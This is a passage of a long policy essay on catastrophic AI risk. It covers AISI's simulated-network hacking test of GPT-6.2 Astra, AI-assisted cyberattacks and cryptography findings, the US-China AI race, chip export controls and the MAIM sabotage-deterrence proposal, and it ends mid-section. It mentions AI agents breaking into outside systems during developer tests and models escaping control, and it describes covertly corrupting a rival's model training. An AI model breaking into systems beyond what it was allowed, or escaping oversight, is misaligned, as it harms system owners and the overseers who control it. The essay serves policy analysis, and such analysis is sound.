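The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network followed good security practices and contained no deliberate way in, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

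Twelve successes out of twelve is much firmer evidence than anything from the biology trials. If the model's true success rate on this network were below about 78 per cent, it would succeed in all twelve attempts less than one time in twenty. Models have also improved quickly. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's earlier network, which was small and weakly defended, and it succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

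The test was still easier for the models than attacking a real target would be. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the evaluators had switched off the safeguards that apply to public users. A setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and no security staff were trying to stop them. The models could therefore set off alarms without consequence, whereas an intruder who did so on a real network might be thrown out.

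The result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, the top level on its scale. Under OpenAI's rules a model can reach that level in two ways. It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is closer to the second description. On the first, the security firm Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra had improved greatly but still had limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates for finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

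| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

### What attackers have done with it

Reports from real networks show that AI is making attacks more common, but there is little sign so far that it has changed what they can achieve. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC warned of "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers adapted security professionals' tools for testing defences, and ran them on cheap open models or on illegally bought access to commercial models. The tools search continuously and learn immediately from failed attempts. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

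The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses these attackers exploited and said good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The tools are also noisy on a network, which helps defenders detect them, although later versions may be quieter. Nothing in this account resembles the two-month regional blackout that CNAS used to illustrate a catastrophe. People launched these attacks, unlike the cases in which AI agents broke into outside systems during their developers' tests.

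Discoveries of software flaws have risen faster than attacks that use them. By early November 2026, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Even a count of exploited flaws would not measure damage, which is the better guide to catastrophic risk.

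Part of the gap between the tests and the attacks exists because many attackers get capable models later. The most capable models have safeguards and their makers can cut off a customer, so many attackers rely on weaker open models. In AISI's cyber tests, open models were six to ten months behind the frontier in 2025, and the lag had shrunk by early 2026. AISI warned that this does not predict when open models will match more recent jumps in ability. But if the lag stayed close to its earlier length, anyone could download a model with Astra's skills before the end of 2027.

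Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, credited AI with helping software makers repair flaws faster than ever. Over time this could favour defence, since no attacker can use a flaw once it is removed. In the short term, the NCSC's David Chismon expects attackers to gain more, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. A small hospital or water company may also take months to install a repair that its supplier issued in a day.

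### The cryptography findings

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms. Because the weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, fixing them means switching to different mathematics. The newer US standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses.

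The announcement followed a week of confusing warnings, which *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) sets out in order. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed a theoretical attack on the newer standards. Independent cryptographers judged it impractical, and the companies later said it was unrelated. Two days after the disclosure, the NSA called for a faster move to those standards. It described the discoveries as "a significant threat" in its own notice, but found no immediate and widespread threat in a joint statement with two other federal bodies, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws...* (2026). Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. By Saturday a US official was assuring reporters that "bank accounts are not being drained".

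Both notices could be right. A weakness that is too expensive to exploit against ordinary bank customers may still endanger secrets that a government must keep for decades. A foreign intelligence service can also record encrypted messages now and read them once it has a better method. Switching to new standards doesn't protect messages it has already collected.

Outsiders cannot check how serious the findings are, because the companies are withholding their methods. There are two reasons to believe the weaknesses are real. The companies reported them to US officials, who took them seriously enough to call for a faster switch to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI have also moved up their own switch, from several years away to the first half of 2027, which they would be unlikely to do just for publicity. The findings are therefore good evidence that AI can discover weaknesses that human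 experts missed, but not yet that an attacker could use those weaknesses cheaply or at scale.

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. Neither company announced a halt to this research. Citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, they argued that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries".

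Whether a pause would help depends largely on how close others are. If a Chinese laboratory is a few months behind, stopping American research would leave defenders ignorant of flaws that an enemy is about to find. If nobody else is close, each new discovery creates a secret that would be disastrous if stolen, and the case for a pause is much stronger. Under Matheny's checklist at IARPA, officials were supposed to consider this risk of theft before starting a programme. The two companies are poorly placed to decide alone, since a pause would hold back their own research. Officials would have an interest too, because part of the NSA's job is to break other countries' codes.

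### Was the risk assumed before anyone measured it?

Critics accept that an AI-assisted biological attack is possible in principle, but complain that governments and companies treated the risk as established while the research was still poor. Sara Hooker of Cohere Labs, the research arm of an AI company, and several co-authors reviewed the studies on chatbots and biological design tools. They found the work "nascent, often speculative in nature" or weak in its methods and transparency, and concluded that existing systems did not appear to pose an immediate risk. They asked for a sound account of how AI would increase the danger, and then rigorous testing of it.

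The order of events supports them. President Biden's executive order included help with biological weapons in its definition of a risky model in October 2023, three months before RAND published its planning exercise and more than two years before Hong and colleagues reported their laboratory trial. The trial was also a rare test of experts' intuitions. Before the results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of novices would complete the central tasks without AI and 27 per cent with it. In fact, 6.6 per cent completed them without AI and 5.2 per cent with it.

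The forecasters clearly failed to foresee how hard the work would be, but it is less clear that they misjudged AI's effect. They expected AI to multiply success by about 2.25, which falls within the trial's range of 0.24 to 2.62. The critics can fairly say that nobody has demonstrated a large uplift in the laboratory, but they cannot cite the trial as proof that there is none.

Defenders of early action reply that officials cannot wait for the most convincing evidence, because that evidence would be an attack. This argument is persuasive when the possible harm is a pandemic, and even a small uplift could matter if enough people attempted an attack. But it justifies cheap precautions better than expensive ones, and it doesn't establish how much uplift should trigger a restriction. Better trials could provide some guidance on that threshold. They would need more participants, easier tasks or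 longer periods, so that more than a handful of people succeed, and organisers would have to repeat them as models improve.

The complaint is now much weaker for hacking. Evaluators have repeatedly measured AI's hacking ability, which has grown within months, and security agencies see attackers using AI on real networks. Nobody has yet measured whether AI makes a catastrophic attack more likely, in addition to making ordinary attacks more frequent. Trump's June 2026 order asks officials to measure only hacking, where the evidence is better. It doesn't cover the field in which a single successful attacker might kill the most people.

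## Would losing an AI race be the catastrophe, or would racing cause it?

Both fears are reasonable. Which one should guide policy depends mainly on how decisive an AI lead would be and how much a race would raise the risk of disaster. People who want the United States to race think a rival with superintelligence could dominate the world permanently. Their critics think a race is more likely to end in war or in AI that nobody can control. There is little public evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence, and nobody has measured the value of a lead or the danger of racing.

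### The case for getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling superhuman AI, made the best-known case for racing in a book-length essay, *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected machines to match human experts as soon as 2027, Lawfare reported. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, an outline on the Effective Altruism Forum, companies would then use those machines for AI research, and superintelligence would follow about a year later. Superintelligence would speed up every branch of science, including weapons research. If decades of military progress took only a year, a country one year behind would face weapons decades ahead of its own.

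Aschenbrenner feared that if China won the AI race, it could establish a stable, worldwide totalitarian order, which would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. People who accept this reasoning see delay as a risk comparable to extinction.

Those who fear losing the race also argue that a lead would make it easier to keep AI under control. Aschenbrenner called control of superhuman systems an unsolved problem and thought "a healthy lead" would help to solve it, because the leader could "cash in" part of its margin to work on safety. A country can stop for six months and stay in front if it is two years ahead, but not if it is only two months ahead.

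In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a similar idea at the top of its annual recommendations. It called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. The original Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025). Investors in Stargate, a single private venture, have promised between $100 billion and $500 billion for data centres and other AI infrastructure. A government programme might therefore contribute secrecy and central control more than money.

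Company leaders and officials have used similar language. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote of an "eternal 1991", in which the United States and its allies would keep the kind of advantage they had after the Soviet collapse. In August 2026 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called for measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In September Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

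Some of these people stand to gain from a race. Zuckerberg and Amodei run companies that would benefit from government support, and Lawfare noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the essay's thesis. These interests are a reason to check their claims, though they don't make the claims false.

History gives the argument some support. In 1790 Europe accounted for about a quarter of the world's manufacturing and China about a third. By 1900, after Europe had industrialised, it accounted for 62 per cent and China 6 per cent, according to figures the defence analyst Paul Scharre cites in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. A technological lead can turn into domination, but this one took more than a century, and the case for racing depends on something similar happening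 within a few years.

The atomic bomb is a less encouraging precedent. Only the United States had it for the first four years, which gave Washington great influence but no lasting control over Moscow. Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence, unlike a bomb, can improve itself and design other weapons.

### Why chip controls united two camps

Limits on chip exports appealed to both people who feared China and people who feared AI itself. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, and developers need many thousands of them to train a frontier model, so a government can restrict chips far more easily than ideas or code. Security hawks supported the October 2022 controls because they expected them to slow China's laboratories and armed forces. People worried about loss of control hoped the controls would keep the number of frontier developers down and give the leader more time to deal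 with safety problems. They also saw that a government that knows where the chips are could one day check whether a rival was keeping an agreement to limit training.

Both camps want the United States to have a lead over China in AI, but they disagree about what to do with it. Hawks want to extend the lead, while people worried about AI risk want American companies to use some of it to proceed more cautiously. Chip controls alone do not settle the disagreement, because they slow China without requiring American companies to slow down.

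The bigger split has been over whether to sell chips to China. In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip there under conditions. AI Frontiers described the policy as a bet that hardware sales would "buy software loyalty". Anthropic had urged the administration earlier that year to keep strict limits, which put it at odds with Nvidia. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a check of the essay's forecasts, Dubach finds that looser export controls departed from the security response Aschenbrenner had expected. The forecasts about computing and energy have held up better than those about politics.

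By November 2026 it looked doubtful that chip sales would make China dependent on American technology. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind".

On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their end users. Exporters also face new licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who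 used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

The new rule could satisfy both of the original camps. It closes a gap that hawks in Congress had complained about, and it resembles the customer checks that Jeff Alstott of RAND recommended in 2023. But some people who fear loss of control now distrust chip controls altogether. AI Frontiers listed an earlier round among the signs that the United States was moving towards a race, because the controls aimed to deny rivals essential hardware. These critics think a policy meant to buy time for safety may convince Beijing that it has to hurry.

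### What racing could cost

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues against racing because of three dangers. The United States might lose, since at most one side can win and nothing guarantees that the United States will. The race might also start a war, or humanity might lose control of the technology, whichever country builds it.

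Uncertainty could lead to war, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. Either side might also fear that the other would soon be able to find its hidden submarines or block its missiles, and strike before that happened. Taiwan produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips, which adds to the danger of a conflict over the island that people already feared. Rendall and colleagues are cautious about this part of their argument. They think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless research programme.

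Their argument about control is more persuasive, because it assumes only that the two countries would hurry. A powerful system is quicker to build if it doesn't also have to be made safe. A race would leave less time for safety research, and secrecy would make it harder for the two countries to share what they learned.

The US military has skipped tests under pressure before. Scharre cites the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Investigators found that schedule pressure had led the programme to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later contributed to a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. The case supports the claim that haste causes accidents, but it also shows that haste can have domestic causes. If the rivalry with China ended, American AI companies would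 still have reason to hurry because they compete with one another.

AI Frontiers argues that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, China has a strong reason to attack the US project before it succeeds. Losing control of a system powerful enough to defeat every army would also be disastrous. The few people who commanded it could ignore Congress and the courts, which would destroy the democracy the race was supposed to protect. Supporters of racing can avoid this argument by claiming only that superintelligence would bring a large advantage rather than a decisive one. But then losing would be a serious setback, not a catastrophe, and they would have much less reason to accept the risks.

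Rendall and colleagues also argue that a healthy lead helps only if the leader chooses to use it for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. Trump did sign the White House Accord on safety in September 2026. But when he agreed to an alert system with China that month, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A government that thinks this way may never consider its lead long enough to use for safety.

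### Is China racing?

Scharre argued in 2021 that military competition in AI was not an arms race in the usual sense. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires two rivals to increase military spending by more than 10 per cent a year, compared with the historical norm of 4 or 5 per cent. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, or about 0.7 per cent of its budget. The figures are old, but even today's enormous private investment wouldn't meet the definition, because most of it does not go into weapons.

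Scharre preferred the term "security dilemma", for a situation in which steps that one country takes to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. He worried most that if one army lets machines make faster decisions, its rivals may feel forced to do the same, until people can no longer follow the fighting. Automated trading poses a similar problem, but a regulator can make stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too fast, whereas no one can make armies pause. Even if Scharre is right that "arms race" is the wrong label, countries can still cut corners.

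Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence specifically. They find neither the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons nor public talk from Beijing of beating the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, who concludes that the story of such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

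Chinese experts have expressed some of the same fears as Americans. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements from both countries. Computer scientists at Peking University warned that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. A Chinese standards body told companies to be cautious with any model that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. The same body listed content that violates "core Socialist values" among the main security risks, so Chinese officials who talk about AI security may partly mean censorship.

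Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks. Their collection therefore shows that influential people in China hold these views, but not how common the views are or whether China's leaders share them.

China's official proposals are also hard to interpret. In 2023 its government called for testing AI systems according to their level of risk and supported discussion of a United Nations body to govern AI. A government that feared AI would want such rules, but so would one that was behind and hoped to slow the leader. Chinese companies' use of rented chips in Southeast Asia is just as ambiguous, because they need computing power for ordinary products as well as for any attempt at superintelligence. And a secret state programme would not appear in public statements. The evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that China has openly joined a race, but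 it does not rule out a hidden one.

### How much added risk is worth taking?

An example with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a president must choose between racing and caution, and values a safe American win at 100, a safe Chinese win at 50 and a shared disaster, such as loss of control, at 0. Caution carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster. If there is no disaster, the United States wins 40 per cent of the time if it is cautious and 70 per cent if it races.

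Value of caution = 0.95 × (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50) = 66.5

Value of racing = (1 − r) × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50) = (1 − r) × 85

Here r is the total risk of disaster in a race. The two values are equal when r is about 22 per cent, so racing is the worse choice if it adds more than about 17 percentage points to the original 5 per cent.

The result depends heavily on how bad it would be to lose:

| Value of a safe Chinese win | Added risk at which racing becomes worse |
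|---|---|
| 10 (almost as bad as disaster) | 35 points |
| 50 (halfway between) | 17 points |
| 90 (almost as good as an American win) | 3 points |

Someone who expects a Chinese victory to bring permanent tyranny would choose a number near 10 and could rationally accept a great deal of danger. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have warned that officials might reason this way and tolerate a "double-digit risk" of losing control. Someone who thinks humanity would still have a long and varied future under Chinese leadership would choose a number near 90 and accept very little danger.

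The limit also depends on how much racing improves the chance of winning. If racing raised that chance only from 40 to 50 per cent, and losing was still worth 50, the limit would fall from 17 points to about 6.

These calculations assume that China would behave the same way whatever the United States did. If American caution made China cautious too, the United States might have the same chance of winning whether both countries raced or both held back. Racing would then gain nothing, and any added risk would make it the worse choice. AI Frontiers argues that the two countries are in a "trust dilemma" of this kind, in which each prefers restraint as long as it believes the other will also hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither can rely on the other's promise of restraint unless someone can enforce it.

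Aschenbrenner would dispute the assumption that racing adds risk. If the United States built a long lead and used it for safety work, racing could both lower the risk of disaster and raise the chance of winning. This argument depends on whether the United States, once ahead, would stop to do that work.

### What would settle the dispute

The most useful thing to know about China would be whether its leaders have ordered a crash programme to build superintelligence. Warning signs would include officials gathering the country's best chips for one project, leading researchers suddenly ceasing to publish, and companies no longer releasing their strongest models openly. AI Frontiers expects intelligence agencies to spot such a project from its energy use, construction sites and staff movements. This seems too confident, because companies already build huge data centres for commercial AI, and a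 satellite photograph doesn't show what a building's owners plan to train. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

It would also help to know how Beijing would respond to American restraint. Statements cannot establish that, but the two countries could get some evidence from a small reciprocal step, such as each letting outsiders inspect one large computing cluster.

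The size of the US lead depends on what is measured. China may be years behind in chips, as Bessent believes, but openly available models, many of them Chinese, were only months behind the frontier in AISI's cyber tests. Either estimate is a problem for supporters of racing. If the lead is years long, the United States has room to be more cautious now, and if it is only months long, it will leave little time for safety work later. The supporters' best reply is that the lead is long only because American companies keep moving fast.

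It is also unclear how long a lead would last or what it would be worth in a war. Spies could steal a model in far less time than it took to train. Horowitz's example of the aircraft carrier suggests that being first may not be enough. The case for racing would be much stronger if a superhuman system solved a hard military problem in a test, such as tracking submarines, and no countermeasure worked. If cheap countermeasures kept working, the case would be much weaker.

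### The talks of 2026

The US and Chinese governments are now talking about AI while competing over it. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety, and that former US officials thought the talks would give Washington useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Officials held the first session in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

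Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House uses a different name for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

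Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Those details matter because a company whose model has escaped a test may not want its own government to know, let alone a rival's, and a warning that arrives days late is of little use. By early December there was no public sign that the November session had taken place.

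Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

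That promise addresses Scharre's fear of a contest in speed, although neither country can easily check whether the other's officers make decisions or merely approve a machine's. The promise doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI. Bessent told CNBC that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories still needed to stay ahead. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

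## Can superintelligence be deterred like nuclear weapons?

Deterrence might slow a race to superintelligence, but it would probably be much less reliable than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. To deter superintelligence, a state would have to threaten to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeded, relying on its own estimate of how close the rival was. The main proposal of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

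### The three-part strategy

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) that March in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt had chaired the AI commission that reported in 2021, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. They argued that a state close to building superintelligence would threaten all the others, because it could dominate them if it kept control of the system and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. People who fear China and people who fear AI itself can both accept this reasoning, just as both accepted chip controls.

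The strategy has three parts:

- Deterrence uses the threat of sabotage to discourage any state from trying to gain sole control of superintelligence.
- Nonproliferation keeps dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track uranium, and companies would guard their trained models and build in safeguards.
- Competitiveness keeps the United States economically and militarily strong, for instance by making more advanced chips at home in case a war cuts off supplies from Taiwan.

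A state would escalate in steps, starting with spying to learn what to target. It might then use insiders or hackers to secretly corrupt a model's training, so that the model performs badly and its developers cannot tell why. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes on data centres would come later, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI.

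Hendrycks and colleagues said they were not advocating such attacks. They thought states could already sabotage one another's projects and would be tempted to. They said governments should therefore reduce the danger by explaining in advance what would provoke them, putting data centres far from cities, and finding ways to verify what a rival's data centres are doing.

*Superintelligence Strategy* opposed the "Manhattan Project-like program" that a congressional advisory commission had recommended in November 2024. It argued that a huge government complex would be easy to spot from space and easy to attack, and that China would not wait for it to succeed. According to the paper, the plan assumed that rivals would accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of a runaway AI, without trying to prevent either.

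### Three premises

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has set out the argument more formally. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assumes that the United States is ahead and that China does the sabotage:

1. China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence.
2. If China expects that, it will sabotage American AI projects.
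3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney puts the first premise at about 70 per cent and each of the other two at about 60 per cent, assuming the earlier ones hold. On these estimates, the chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent, so the argument would probably fail even though each step is more likely than not to hold.

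The figure depends on Delaney's definition of sabotage, which counts only Chinese action that delays American AI by at least six months. The first two premises alone therefore give a 42 per cent chance of such a delay, whether or not Washington gives in. The definition also leaves out the case where deterrence works best, in which American leaders hold back because they expect sabotage and China never has to attack.

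China's expectations depend on how much power superintelligence would bring. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) focus on an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. Like Aschenbrenner, they think this could turn a short lead into an overwhelming advantage.

But even a superintelligence might struggle to disarm a nuclear power. Delaney notes that a state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable every missile would probably miss some, perhaps dozens. If China's leaders trusted their arsenal to survive, they would have much less reason to start a conflict over data centres. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might not feel threatened until it was too late to act.

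### Seeing what a rival is doing

MAIM requires each side to know roughly how far the other has got. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubted that this was possible. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on better algorithms, which are harder to observe. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built for much less money than comparable American ones. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

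Arnold described two mistakes American analysts could make. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, take it for a bid for superintelligence and set off a sabotage plan. Or they might miss a new kind of model and do nothing while China took the lead. Fear of the second mistake makes the first more likely, because a government that thinks it is about to lose everything won't want to wait for better intelligence.

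More spying would not entirely solve the problem. An agent who can report on a rival's progress can usually steal the work too, so the rival cannot tell monitoring from theft. Chinese companies are also harder to infiltrate than American laboratories, which have weak security, but many Chinese companies publish their models openly.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could lead to war but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They hope that chip location checks and AI-assisted inspections will eventually let each side see more. Their reply is only partly convincing, because bad intelligence is more dangerous for a government that has built the means of sabotage and promised to use them. The inspection tools are also largely undeveloped, and states that distrust each other enough to need them may be slow to let inspectors in.

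### Deciding when to act

Even with perfect information, a government would have to decide how much progress was too much. A nuclear launch is a single unmistakable event, but AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem" in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, because if the leader advances in small enough steps, no single step seems worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja draw the line at an intelligence recursion, which they define as fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from research in which AI merely assists people. The definition is clear in theory but would be hard to apply, because a laboratory can hand over its work to AI one task at a time. An inspector would have to distinguish a laboratory where AI does nearly all the research from one where it does all of it, and the building and staff might be the same in both cases.

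They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney similarly argues that pilots might shoot down Russian aircraft near NATO territory even though no rule specifies exactly when.

AI differs from those examples because it is harder to stay well away from an unclear line. Russia can do so by not sending the aircraft, and it loses little. An AI company moves towards the line every month in the ordinary course of business, and stopping early would be very expensive. Vague threats might make the company's government more cautious, but it still would not know where to stop.

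### Stopping a project in time

Today's frontier projects are exposed to attack because they depend on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings so large and hot that moving them underground would be difficult. Hendrycks and Khoja add that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years without an attack on American or Chinese soil.

Stopping a whole country's AI programme would be much harder than damaging one building. The most influential early criticism of the proposal came less than two weeks after it appeared, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* by three RAND analysts (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They doubted that the threat was credible. Mazarr later wrote that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers could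 also rebuild damaged sites, move training elsewhere or spread it across many locations.

Nuclear weapons exploded high in the atmosphere might do enough damage. According to Delaney, a few such explosions could wreck electronics across the United States and set AI back by years. But they would also wreck much else, and Washington might well treat them as the start of a nuclear war. These consequences make the threat less believable than threats of other sabotage, even though the explosions would set AI back the most.

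The speed of AI progress is another difficulty for MAIM. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis warned that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give it months to years. MAIM depends on the longer estimate, because a project that finishes in days leaves a rival no time to issue escalating warnings. But very slow progress undermines MAIM too, since a rival that can keep up has no reason to attack.

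### Whether the threat calms or provokes

Rehman and colleagues objected to the threat itself. If the punishment for building superintelligence is losing the project, it leaves a country no worse off than giving the project up voluntarily, so the country may as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails.

A little algebra shows what the threat would need. Let V be the value of the project to the state building it, and p the chance that sabotage succeeds. Let C be the further harm that a successful attack brings, such as destroyed equipment or wider fighting. If stopping is worth nothing, carrying on is worth:

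(1 − p) × V − p × C

The threat deters only if this is below zero, so C must exceed V × (1 − p) ÷ p. The further harm must be greater than a quarter of the project's value if sabotage works four times in five, and greater than its entire value if sabotage works half the time. The less reliable the sabotage, the more the threat depends on fear of the wider war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also expect the threat to push both sides towards an agreement. This last argument is stronger than the others, because if China stops when the United States does, stopping has some value for Washington, and a milder threat may be enough.

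They also think a state could use small attacks as warnings, making each one more serious until the rival understood. But the smaller attacks rely on secrecy, and engineers who mistake sabotage for a software fault learn nothing about what China will tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't require the victim to know who was responsible. That is true if the only aim is to make racing less rewarding, but if the attacks are also meant as warnings, the victim has to know whom to negotiate with.

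Rehman and colleagues feared that each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Washington might also answer sabotage with force. Wildeford and Delaney note that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might then decide that even American domination was a smaller risk than nuclear war.

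Hendrycks and Khoja say these critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from superintelligence. They reject the charge that threatening sabotage is aggressive, comparing the threat to self-defence against a state seeking total dominance. They add that norms can change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They are right that a frightened government might attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But they also advise governments not to protect AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation, and that advice has its own risks.

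The nonproliferation part of their strategy calls for companies to keep thieves out, while deterrence works better if a foreign intelligence service can get in. Delaney concludes that supporters of MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI developers. Security would then have to be good enough to stop a criminal gang but not a superpower. The range between the two was always narrow, and it has narrowed further now that AI gives gangs some of the skills that only states once had.

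Deterrence would also be of little use once an AI system had escaped its makers' control. A threat works on someone who understands it and wants to avoid the punishment, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that an uncontrolled AI might not respond that way. MAIM can influence only the people who decide whether to build such a system.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds

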